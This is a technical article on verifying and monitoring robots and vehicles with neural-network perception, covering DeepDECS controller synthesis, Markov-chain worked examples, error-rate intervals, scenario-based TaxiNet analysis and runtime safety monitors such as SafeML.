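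In the perfect-perception chain, an encounter puts the robot on a collision course with probability 0.25 and on a clear course with probability 0.75. The tool splits each of these two states into four, one for each combination of network output and check result. For example, the state in which the robot is on a collision course, the network classifies the course as clear and the check passes has a probability of 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008. The new chain includes the true situation as well as the network's output because the true situation determines whether the robot collides. The probability of waiting may depend only on the output and the check result. Calinescu and colleagues prove that this construction always produces a valid Markov chain in which the controller's choices do not depend on the true situation.

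### Two controllers worked out by hand

The counts are enough to compare two simple controllers without any software, though the paper does not make this comparison. One controller waits whenever the network predicts a collision course. The other also waits after every unverified "clear".

Each time the robot looks while another agent is nearby, it sets off on a collision course (probability h), sets off safely (g) or waits (w).

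| Probability | Waits on a predicted collision | Also waits on an unverified "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.25 × 533/5,621 = 0.0237 | 0.25 × 180/5,621 = 0.0080 |
| g | 0.75 × 33,666/43,379 = 0.5821 | 0.75 × 25,095/43,379 = 0.4339 |
| w | 1 − h − g = 0.3942 | 1 − h − g = 0.5581 |

Let S be the probability of a collision-free leg. With probability 0.2 no agent is nearby, which counts as safe. Otherwise the robot either sets off safely or waits, and after a wait its chance of a safe leg is S again:

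$$S = 0.2 + 0.8\,(g + wS) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S = \frac{0.2 + 0.8g}{1 - 0.8w}$$

For the first controller, this gives 0.6657/0.6846, or 97.2%. For the cautious one, it gives 0.5471/0.5535, or 98.8%.

The probability of a collision provides a check on the arithmetic, because a similar equation gives it separately:

$$\frac{0.8h}{1 - 0.8w}$$

The results are 2.8% and 1.2%, which bring both totals to 100%.

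The expected number of waits satisfies W = 0.8w(1 + W), so

$$W = \frac{0.8w}{1 - 0.8w}$$

which is 0.46 for the first controller and 0.81 for the cautious one. The same equations work for other controllers, and the paper's costs turn the waits into time:

| Controller | Collision-free legs | Expected waits | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 80.0% | 0 | 10.5 |
| Ignores the network and waits half the time | 83.3% | 0.67 | 13.7 |
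| Waits on a predicted collision | 97.2% | 0.46 | 12.3 |
| Also waits on an unverified "clear" | 98.8% | 0.81 | 14.0 |
| Waits until no agent is nearby | 100% | 4.00 | 30.0 |
| Perfect perception, waits on real collision courses | 100% | 0.25 | 11.2 |

Waiting when a collision is predicted is both safer and faster than waiting at random, so the controller that waits at random is not Pareto-optimal. The cautious controller avoids more than half of the remaining collisions but takes 1.7 time units longer per leg.

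The confidence check helps more than this comparison suggests. Without it, a controller cannot distinguish between the two kinds of "clear" output. To reach 98.8%, it would have to wait after every predicted collision and after about 83% of "clear" outputs, chosen at random. That would take 2.5 waits per leg instead of 0.81.

These figures are for a single leg, because the chain ends at the next waypoint, but the requirement covers the robot's whole journey. If a journey had ten legs and the legs were independent, the first controller would complete 76% of journeys without a collision and the cautious one 89%. Neither would meet a limit of 0.9 for the whole journey, although both meet it easily for one leg.

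### A mislabelled state

The engineer has to build the model so that it counts a leg as safe when no agent is nearby. The perfect-perception chain printed in the paper records a collision whenever the robot is about to travel and the last recorded situation is "collision course", which is also the starting value. If the robot looks once and finds no agent, the chain therefore counts a collision. No controller could then exceed 80%, yet Calinescu and colleagues report controllers that satisfy the 0.9 limit, so their results must come from a different version of the chain.

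A related error appears to have affected published figures in a later study of the same robot. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) reports that 93.5% of steps are collision-free with the network's original error rates, but the equations above give 98.7% for the same rates. The chain gives exactly 93.5% if it keeps an old reading. In that case, if the robot waits because of a real collision course, then looks again and finds that the other agent has gone, the chain still counts a collision when the robot sets off.

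Fan and Lin then give error rates for inputs unlike the training data. The network misses 92% of collision courses on these inputs, and they report that the probability falls to 78.8%, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Counting absent agents as safe gives 79.1%, a drop of 20 points. PRISM would compute either version correctly, so its output does not reveal the mistake, but working out one simple controller by hand is an easy way to find it.

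### Searching for controllers

In the third stage, a program searches for waiting probabilities that satisfy the constraint and give the best trade-offs. For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM to analyse every combination. They discarded the combinations that fell below the 0.9 threshold and kept the Pareto-optimal ones among the rest.

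Without a check, there are two waiting probabilities and 11² = 121 combinations. With one check, there are four probabilities and 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. Two checks can require eight probabilities and about 214 million combinations. For larger problems, a genetic algorithm can search part of the space to approximate the Pareto front, but it may miss some of the best controllers.

Calinescu and colleagues also considered a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions from indirect evidence about the true state. They rejected it because the available model checkers could not find controllers for this combination of constraints and goals.

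### What a controller can and cannot achieve

Whatever method the search uses, a controller that relies on the network cannot outperform the best controller with perfect perception, because a controller with perfect perception could reproduce the effects of the network's errors by randomizing its actions. The first controller in the example waits on 91% of real collision courses and 22% of clear paths. A controller with perfect perception could wait at random at those same rates, which would give the same collision probability and journey time.

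In the example, each of the network's four outputs sometimes occurs on a real collision course. A controller that must never set off on a collision course therefore has to wait whichever output it receives, and it moves only when no agent is nearby. It takes 30 time units per leg, compared with 11.2 for a controller with perfect perception. If the requirements were no collisions and at most 15 time units per leg, no controller using this network could meet them.

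Adding a check cannot make the best achievable controller worse. The check divides each group of outputs in two, and a controller that treats both parts alike behaves exactly as it did before, so every old controller is still available. The check also allows new controllers that treat the two parts differently, which helps if one part contains a higher share of mistakes.

Even a bad check can be useful if its error rates are known. Calinescu and colleagues compare it with a weather forecast that is always wrong. People who know this find the forecast as useful as a perfect one, because they can take an umbrella when it predicts dry weather. If the forecasts are random, people learn to ignore them. In the same way, the measured error rates show how informative each check result is, and the search uses the result accordingly.

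The theorem applies to the best controller in the model, assuming exact error rates and no penalty for running the check. In practice, each new check divides the same test data into twice as many groups, so the estimated rates become less certain. The search may then select a controller because a small group happened to contain no mistakes. For example, Chen and colleagues' network misclassified 15 arteries as veins. Two checks would divide these errors among four groups, some of which might contain one case or none.

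### Results for the robot

Calinescu and colleagues compared the Pareto fronts for perfect perception and for the network with no check, each check alone, and both checks together. As expected, perfect perception gave the best front and the network without checks the worst. Either check brought the front closer to the perfect-perception front, and using both brought it closest. The local robustness check did slightly better than the confidence check.

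*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, measures the distances between these fronts. It used less data and required a probability of only 0.75 for the robot. It scores each front in two ways. The first is the average distance from each point on the perfect-perception front to the nearest point on the front being scored, where lower is better. The second, called hypervolume, is the area between the front and a fixed point that represents poor results on both goals, where higher is better.

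| Checks | Robot: distance | Robot: hypervolume | Driver: distance | Driver: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 9.83 | 300.16 | 831,000 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 10.00 | 48.35 | 893,000 |
| Local robustness | 0.13 | 10.01 | 77.85 | 852,000 |
| Both | 0.11 | 10.03 | 40.78 | 894,000 |

In both applications, most of the improvement comes from the first check. The scores are hard to interpret in practical terms because they combine two different quantities. A distance of 300 is possible only because the driver scores use raw units. In those units, nuisance runs into the thousands and risk only to about 100, so the distance mostly reflects nuisance. An engineer would learn more from the extra time needed to reach a given level of safety, as in the comparison of 2.5 waits with 0.81.

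The journal paper also tests a baseline that assumes the network is always right. The expected results of its controllers differed from the actual ones, and only two points on its expected front satisfied the 0.9 constraint. Calinescu and colleagues attribute this to the network's lower accuracy on clear paths (78%) than on collision courses (91%), which makes the expected results too pessimistic. In the worked example, the network classifies 39% of encounters as collision courses, although only 25% are.

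This is a weak baseline, because few careful engineers would assume that a network with 79% accuracy is perfect. DeepDECS without checks is a fairer comparison. It uses only the ordinary confusion matrix, which engineers usually already have, and needs no extra software on the robot.

In the earlier version, Calinescu and colleagues also ran the Pareto-optimal controllers in their robot simulator. They simulated 300 journeys for each controller, 100 each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The average travel times and collision rates came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer.

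That supports the calculation but is limited evidence about real robots. The simulator also produced the network's training data, the test data and the travel times in the model. The simulator represents the robot and the other agent as circles on a flat surface. The network receives the agent's exact position and speed, so the simulation omits the errors of a real camera or laser scanner.

### Keeping a driver attentive

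The other application is a self-driving car that may need the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can respond with any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration, which gives eight options including no alert.

Calinescu and colleagues modelled the driver as a Markov chain that updates every 4 seconds, with transition probabilities from historical data. An attentive driver who receives no alert stays attentive for the next step with probability 0.99775, so attention lapses after about 30 minutes on average. An inattentive driver stays inattentive with probability 0.809 even when all three alerts are on.

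Each step has a risk score of 0 for an attentive driver, 1 for a semi-attentive one and 4 for an inattentive one. Alerts have a nuisance score, which is higher when the driver is attentive. Using all three alerts together scores 20 per step for an attentive driver and 6 for a semi-attentive or inattentive one. Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk may not exceed 100 and expected nuisance may not exceed 6,000. The controller should keep both as low as possible.

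A 45-minute trip has 675 steps, so the risk limit allows an average of 0.15 points per step. A driver who was inattentive for 25 steps, or 100 seconds, would use up the whole trip's allowance. The network adds risk when it misses an inattentive driver and nuisance when it mistakes an attentive driver for an inattentive one.

This deterministic controller assigns one of the eight alert options to each combination of class and check result. With no check, there are 8³ = 512 possible controllers. With two checks there are up to 8¹², or about 69 billion, so Calinescu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search them.

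The confidence check was far more useful here than the local robustness check, the reverse of the result for the robot. Adding the robustness check to the confidence check made almost no visible difference to the front. No point on the baseline's expected front met both limits.

The network's data came from people in a driving simulator, which makes them more realistic than the robot's circles. The controllers' results, however, were calculated from the Markov chain, with no drivers responding to the alerts. The chain's probabilities stay the same throughout the trip, so it would not capture a change such as people starting to ignore an alert after the twentieth time.

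### Computing cost

The search for the robot's controllers took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop for each combination of checks. For the driver system, Calinescu and colleagues allowed the genetic algorithm five hours on five processors. Engineers do the search once, before each system goes into operation, so neither time is a serious obstacle.

The checks have to run every time the network produces an output. On the laptop, the confidence check took as little as 0.2 milliseconds, and both checks together took up to 110.2 milliseconds in the driver system. This delay hardly matters in a system that decides every 4 seconds, but it could in a robot that tracks a moving vein.

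Larger systems may be harder to handle because the number of controller settings grows in proportion to the number of classes and system states and doubles with each added check. The number of possible controllers grows much faster. Calinescu and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same genetic algorithm found good approximations among more than 10⁸⁶ combinations, but they also say that networks with many more classes still need testing. According to the project's website, *DeepDECS*, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, the tool, networks and data are public, so other engineers can try the method on their own robots.

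### More detailed error rates, or none

DeepDECS uses one set of error rates for all collision courses. A real network probably misses some more often than others, for instance when the other agent is turning. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a separate distribution of network outputs for each true state of the system in each kind of environment. These distributions go into a Markov chain together with the controller and the robot's motion, much as in DeepDECS.

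Using a separate error distribution for each state in each environment can represent a network that does worse in particular places or lighting, but it needs enough test data for every combination. With 100 states and 5 environments, there would be 500 distributions to estimate. If the 49,000 cases in the collision example were spread evenly over them, each distribution would be estimated from 98 cases.

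*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) constructs a controller without using error rates. A search program looks for simulated runs in which the robot becomes unsafe, and the method builds a simple model of the perception errors from those runs. It then constructs a controller that stays safe despite these errors, and the search starts again with the new controller. In simulations of lane keeping and automatic braking, the process ended with safe controllers.

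The approach suits systems in which even rare collisions are unacceptable, because it does not accept them in exchange for shorter journeys. But it does not produce a probability, and the final controller protects only against errors that the simple model includes, so it is not prepared for kinds of mistakes that the search missed.

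## Does the probabilistic model match the real robot?

A model checker's answer is only as good as the error rates and the assumptions in the Markov chain. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, already used a confusion matrix to compute how likely a system is to meet its specification, though only for surroundings that do not change. DeepDECS handles changing surroundings, but any method that replaces a network with one fixed table of error rates makes four assumptions:

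- The test data are a fair sample of what the robot will meet in operation.
- The measured error rates are exact.
- The error rate depends only on what the model records, such as "collision course".
- Each error is independent of the previous one.

### Looking again at the same obstacle

Suppose an inspection robot meets a trolley parked in a corridor. Its network misses 5% of well-lit obstacles and 50% of badly lit ones, and one obstacle in ten is badly lit. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, which is close to that of the collision network of Calinescu and colleagues.

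The table gives the probability that the robot drives into the trolley under two rules and three assumptions about the errors.

| How the errors behave | Looks three times, stops if any look detects the trolley | Looks up to ten times, sets off at the first "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| New 9.5% chance of a miss on every look | 0.09% | 63% |
| 5% or 50% chance on every look, depending on the light | 1.3% | 46% |
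| Same answer on every look | 9.5% | 9.5% |

All three rows are consistent with the same confusion matrix. Under the three-look rule, assuming independent errors can make a collision seem a hundred times rarer than it is. Under the other rule, every look is another chance to miss, so the same assumption overstates the danger. Engineers therefore can't rely on the independence assumption to be cautious.

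The Markov chain of Calinescu and colleagues samples a new error and a new situation for the other agent each time the robot looks. That may be reasonable if the agent moves on while the robot waits, but not if the agent is a parked trolley.

The same problem arises in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate an aeroplane's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. A runtime check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and the camera then takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

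The check passed 9,125 of 11,108 test images, so the model gives every new image a 17.9% chance of rejection, independent of earlier results. With a limit of three, the probability of a handover at any time step would be 0.179³, or 0.6%. If glare causes the first rejection and lasts for all three images, the probability is close to 17.9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small probability of handover as a point in favour of the fail-safe, but it may be small largely because the model assumes independence. They also treat errors in distance and heading as independent to keep the model simple, although both come from the same image.

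### Differences that the model does not record

Adding the light to the model's state would solve part of the problem with the trolley, but other things can also affect the error rate. Turnquist (2025) observes in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that perception error varies greatly with the system's state. The method divides the possible states into regions and computes a separate conformal bound on the error in each. In two case studies, this gave less conservative results than earlier methods.

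A new controller can change the error rate too. If a network often misses agents that are very close, a controller that waits longer may let more agents come close before the robot looks again, so the network faces difficult cases more often than it did in the test set. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a change in the states that a robot visits "control-based shift". Using a separate error rate for each state protects against this shift if the states are detailed enough. A single class for all collision courses, near and far, may be too coarse.

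### From 533 misses to a bound on collisions

The collision network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses. If these were independent samples, the 95% interval for the true miss rate is roughly

$$0.095 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.095 \times 0.905}{5{,}621}}$$

or 8.7% to 10.2%. At the smaller of the two test-set sizes in the DeepDECS paper, 4,000 cases, the same proportions would widen the interval to between 6.8% and 12.2%. Small counts leave far more doubt. The 15 arteries out of 119 that the needle robot's network labelled as veins are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 7% to 20%.

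An interval for each error rate gives an interval for the whole robot. For the controller that waits whenever the network predicts a collision, the earlier equations give the probability of a collision on one leg as

$$\frac{0.8h}{0.2 + 0.8(g + h)}$$

where h is a quarter of the miss rate and g is three quarters of the rate at which the network correctly reports a clear path. This probability rises with h and falls with g, so the worst case combines the highest miss rate with the lowest rate of correct "clear" outputs.

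Using a 97.5% interval for each rate gives at least 95% confidence that both intervals hold at once. The miss rate is then 8.6% to 10.4%, the rate of correct "clear" outputs is 77.2% to 78.1%, and the collision probability is 2.5% to 3.0%. The point estimate of the collision probability was 2.8%, so sampling error is a minor concern for this robot.

In larger models, many uncertain rates interact. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which turns the counts in a confusion matrix into a confidence interval for a property of the whole system. FACT could not analyse more than four time steps within a two-hour limit, whereas PRISM, using fixed rates, analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. When computing the intervals, they also left out every type of error that never appeared in the data. For example, the network never mistook a plane turned to one side for one turned to the other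 in 2,101 images, but this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.14%.

None of these intervals accounts for changed conditions. A hundred times as many summer images would narrow the interval for the miss rate to between 9.4% and 9.6%, but the miss rate in snow could still be very different.

### A separate error table for each condition

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their TaxiNet model from one set of images, on which the network classified the heading correctly 70% of the time. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues split these images by lighting and found that accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. The 70% figure is therefore too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

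The kind of error also changed between bright and dark images. When the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as a turn to one particular side. It classified 499 dark images correctly and misclassified 621 as a turn to that same side.

Watson and colleagues build a Markov chain for each condition. In each state, they add up the probabilities of all the network outputs that would make the controller move the plane to a given next state. They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario, and summarise each scenario by a vector b and a matrix A. For each starting state, b gives the probability of an error, and A gives the probabilities of finishing in each of the other states. The error probability for one scenario followed by another is

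$$b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

One of their examples has two states. From state 1, the system fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and the scenario happens twice, the error probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, an error meant that the plane strayed more than 8 m from the centre line or turned more than 35° from it. Each scenario lasted 20 steps. These are the worst-case results if the plane starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9:

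| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Single table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table makes the system look ten times worse than it is in good light and much better than it is in the dark. Using it also amounts to sampling new lighting at every step, so the model never contains a long stretch of darkness. The order of the conditions matters too, because a plane that has just left a dark stretch may already be off course.

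The method also gave useful results for a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. The probability of a crash or a missed time limit was 33.8% for four left turns, 6.9% for four right turns and zero for four straight sections. An engineer could use these figures to restrict the track or collect more data on left turns.

### Unknown order of conditions

Usually nobody knows in advance when a robot will enter a dark corridor. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions (probabilities of being in each state) with two properties. From any distribution in the set, each scenario causes an error with a probability of at most ε. If no error occurs, the system finishes with a distribution that is also in the set. The error probability over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

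$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright light alone, the bound holds with ε = 0.01. For any mixture of bright and dark, it has been proved with ε = 0.306. This gives a bound of 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, which is valid but soon too loose to be useful. For the car, ε was 0.74 with all three types of track and 0.13 without left turns.

The analysis is fast. Preparing the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for the car, and computing the worst-case results for fixed sequences then took less than 0.2 seconds in total. But the tables are still point estimates. The method also assumes that the condition and state together determine the error rates, that errors within a condition are independent from step to step, and that conditions change abruptly, so dusk would need its own table. The authors advise treating the error probabilities with caution because the models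 are highly simplified.

### Checking the model on data from a new place

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine intervals with a check on new data. They divide the possible states into tiles and compute an interval for each error rate in each tile. They use these intervals in an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities may lie anywhere within stated ranges. Some moves can also lead to several neighbouring tiles. The model checker computes a lower bound on the probability of success by assuming the worst combination of rates and moves.

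When the robot moves to a new building, engineers collect data there and label them with the robot's true states. For each tile, the method starts with a uniform distribution over the possible error rates and updates it with the new counts. It then computes the probability that the error rates in the new building lie inside the old intervals.

The collision network's miss rate has an interval of 8.7% to 10.2%. If the network missed 30 of 200 new collision courses, the probability that the new miss rate lies in that interval would be about 1%. If it missed 19, which matches the old rate, the probability would be only 28%, because 200 cases are too few to confirm such a narrow range. With 533 misses in 5,621 new cases, it would be about 94%. A wider interval is easier to confirm but gives a weaker safety bound, and Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

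The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the robot succeeds in the new place with probability at least 1 − β. The confidence concerns whether the old model covers the new place, and the probability of success applies to individual runs.

### Results, and a gap between theorem and experiment

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to get within 2 units of a waypoint it could locate only roughly. The area had 576 tiles, and the researchers collected 200 position estimates in each. In one comparison, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. The robot succeeded in every test run when conditions were unchanged.

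| Conditions | Environments | Success rate | Confidence that the old model still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The separation was perfect, but the shifts were larger than the distance that counted as reaching the waypoint. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. An engineer moving a robot between two similar hospitals would probably face one of those unclear cases.

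The theorem behind the guarantee assumes that the whole model covers the new environment, but Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the tiles. Up to half of the tiles can have a lower value, and the robot may fail in one of those. They chose the median because tiles with little data can make the lowest value very small. Even the lowest value would not give the confidence for the whole model, because if each of 576 tiles independently had 99% confidence, the probability that all of them fit would be about 0.3%.

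A similar problem affects the original intervals. The printed algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in a tile, but not among the tiles, so the chance that every interval is correct may be lower than stated.

The size of the tiles also affects the bound, so a low bound may result from a coarse grid rather than an unsafe robot. In a separate test on the same system, the guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half as wide.

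The second case study used camera images of a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The guarantee was 99.91% for two reported starting states, but in both the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed.

### Choosing between the three approaches

| | One fixed error table | Separate table for each condition | Intervals and a check on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
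| Labelled data needed | Cases for each true class | Cases for each state in each condition | Cases for each tile, and more from each new place |
| Conservatism | Treats measured rates as exact | Uses the worst permitted start, but treats rates as exact | Uses the worst rates in the intervals and the worst moves between tiles |
| Changed conditions | Not covered | Covered if the new condition has its own table | Can reveal that the guarantee no longer applies, but gives no new one |

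For a robot that works in a few known conditions, such as day and night shifts, a separate table for each is probably the best use of limited data. Lighting changed TaxiNet's error probability by a factor of 18, whereas sampling error changed the collision robot's by about a tenth. Engineers can also put intervals into the separate tables.

The interval method needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. The experiment with 576 tiles divided each of the robot's two position coordinates into 24 parts. Six variables divided the same way would produce 191 million tiles. Peper and colleagues call scalability the most obvious limitation and suggest using larger tiles where less detail is needed.

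Fan and Lin's method could be used after a failed check to retrain the network, measure its error rates again and choose new controller settings. It appears to measure the new error rates on data from both the old and the new conditions. If the robot now operates only in the new conditions, including the old data could repeat the problem with TaxiNet's single table.

### Intervals while the robot is running

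Scarbro and Mangal use error intervals in a shield, which is software that blocks unsafe actions during operation. The shield has no access to the true state, so it tracks every belief (a probability for each possible state) that is consistent with the network's outputs so far and with those intervals. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every one of these beliefs.

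The error rates can vary within their intervals from step to step, which is more cautious than assuming one fixed but unknown rate. This helps only partly with the badly lit trolley, which the network may miss every time. If the interval for a miss is 8.7% to 10.2%, three "clear" outputs in a row still count as strong evidence that the path is clear.

The shield improved safety over existing methods on four benchmark problems, one of them based on TaxiNet, but the version with a formal guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version samples possible beliefs instead of covering them all, and does not have that guarantee.

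### Comparing predictions with the robot's logs

Păsăreanu and colleagues, Watson and colleagues, and Peper and colleagues did not compare their predictions with a physical system in operation. Such a comparison could start with outcomes, such as the number of collisions. For the robot of Calinescu and colleagues, the Markov chain predicts collisions on 2.8% of legs if the controller waits after every predicted collision, or about 14 in 500 legs. If the model were right, the chance of 25 or more collisions in 500 legs would be less than 1%.

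Comparing waiting times is an easier test, because it requires neither collisions nor labelled images. For the same controller, the chain predicts a wait after 31.5% of looks, whether or not the robot has just waited. Suppose that in the logs the robot waits after 31.5% of first looks but after 57% of second looks. That would mean either that the other agent tends to stay nearby or that the network tends to repeat its output. The average error rates could still be right, but the chain would underestimate how long the robot gets stuck.

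## Monitoring the robot during operation

It can take hundreds of journeys to find out from the logs that a model of the robot is wrong. But when a robot is about to hit something, a runtime monitor has to trigger a response within about a second.

### From a signal to a response

A monitor compares a signal, such as the network's uncertainty or the distance to the nearest object, with a threshold. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) uses the difference between a robot's expected and actual motion as the signal. If the signal crosses the threshold, a set of rules selects a response, such as slowing down or calling a person, and the robot's controller carries it out.

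The monitor has to raise the alarm and the robot has to respond before the harm occurs. Suppose a drone flies at 5 m/s towards a pole, and its sensors detect the pole at 10 m. Braking at 5 m/s² takes one second and 2.5 m. The drone covers the other 7.5 m in 1.5 seconds, so the monitor has at most that long to raise the alarm. Waiting for three bad readings in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would use up some of this time.

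The sensor's scan rate also matters. *Case Study* (Yang et al., 2024) simulates a small wheeled robot whose laser scanner turns five times a second. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot moves 4.4 cm between scans, while the drone would move a metre in the same time.

Engineers need more than a monitor's detection rate to judge it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) also measures a monitor's effect on the whole system and how much computation it adds.

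### Choosing a threshold

In an invented example, engineers record 1,000 separate minutes of flight by an inspection drone. The perception network loses track of an obstacle in 20 of them. A monitor gives each minute a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
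| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in only 5% of normal minutes. Three out of four alarms are still false because normal minutes far outnumber failures.

The best threshold depends on what the drone does after an alarm. This example gives each missed failure a penalty of 100 points and assumes that the drone's response to an alarm always prevents the harm. If the drone hovers briefly after each alarm, with a penalty of 1 point, the totals for the three thresholds are 315, 465 and 1,015, so 0.3 is best. If it makes an emergency landing instead, with a penalty of 10 points, the totals are 2,250, 1,050 and 1,150, so 0.3 is worst. The difference between the other two totals is too small to trust, since one more missed failure at the middle threshold would almost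 cancel it.

Engineers can also use more than one threshold, so that a moderate score makes the drone hover and a high one makes it land.

### When stopping is unsafe

A factory arm can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. If a suturing robot stops halfway through a stitch, the needle stays in tissue that moves as the patient breathes, and a rigid arm could tear the tissue. Letting go is not always safe either, since the gripper may be holding a bleeding vessel closed. The right response depends on the current step of the operation, so the monitor also needs to track the step. Handing control to the surgeon takes time, because the surgeon first has to work out what went wrong.

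A drone that stops its motors falls. Hovering drains the battery and requires a good position estimate, which the drone may have lost. An emergency landing needs clear ground, which the drone may not find if its perception network has failed.

### A safety model that runs on the robot

The SESAME project's approach is the Executable Digital Dependability Identity (EDDI), a set of models that engineers build at design time and software evaluates during operation. According to CORDIS, an EDDI records safety and security hazards, their causes and effects, and possible corrective actions.

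According to *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025), the idea grew out of a format for packaging an assurance case with the analyses behind it. The executable version adds components for monitoring, diagnosis and response, so an analysis that might otherwise stay in a document can influence what the robot does.

Nikolaou and colleagues used EDDIs on a team of three drones that searches for people after a disaster. Rules called conditional safety certificates combine the results of several monitors. Some monitors rate the reliability of a drone's propulsion, communication and energy supply as high, medium or low. Others estimate how accurately the drone can navigate, from within 0.5 m under the best conditions to within 1 m when it relies on vision.

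Based on these results, the rules allow a drone to continue its mission, hold its position, return to base, or land. A drone must make an emergency landing unless the results confirm that it meets the conditions for another option. Rules for the whole team then determine whether the remaining drones can take over its tasks.

### Predicting component failures

The reliability ratings come from a method called SafeDrones. It combines a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of faults that would cause the drone to fail, with Markov models of individual components. It updates its estimates during the flight using live sensor data.

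The numbers in this example are invented. A drone with six motors can fly with one motor dead but not with two. While all six work, the probability that one fails is 0.0006 per minute. After one fails, the others have to work harder, and the probability that another fails is 0.005 per minute. A Markov model of this drone needs three states: all motors working, one failed, and drone lost.

If all six motors work at the start, the probability of losing the drone within 20 minutes is about 0.06%. When a sensor reports a dead motor, the software moves the model to the "one failed" state, and the probability for the next 20 minutes rises to

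$$1 - 0.995^{20} = 9.5\%$$

The fault tree adds the other components. Suppose that losing the battery or the processor would also bring the drone down, that the probabilities are 1% and 0.1% over the same 20 minutes, and that the failures are independent. The total is then

$$1 - 0.905 \times 0.99 \times 0.999 = 10.5\%$$

compared with 1.2% before the motor failed.

These probabilities can guide the response. If base is five minutes away, the flight back has a 2.5% chance of a second motor failure. Landing within a minute reduces this to 0.5%, but helps only if there is a safe place to land. The estimates depend on the assumed failure rates and on the sensor. If the sensor misses the dead motor, the model stays in the wrong state.

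### Comparing live images with training images

Even when all six of a drone's motors work, its neural network can miss a person because the lighting differs from that in the training images. SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, checks for such differences. On the search drones, it compares a sliding window of recent camera images with a reference set from the training data. The more they differ, the less the drone relies on the network.

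The comparison uses cumulative distributions. For some numerical feature of the images, such as brightness, F(x) is the share of images with a value of at most x. *Keep your Distance* (2022) lists several distances that SafeML can use. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{live}}(x)\big|$$

Another is the Wasserstein distance, the total area between them:

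$$W = \int \big|F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{live}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

Nikolaou and colleagues do not specify which distance their drones used.

For example, suppose the software sorts images into four brightness levels as evening approaches:

| Brightness | Training images at or below this level | Live images at or below this level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 40% | 75% | 0.35 |
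| 150 | 75% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.35. The Wasserstein distance is 50 × (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.20) = 42.5 brightness units, which here equals the drop in average brightness.

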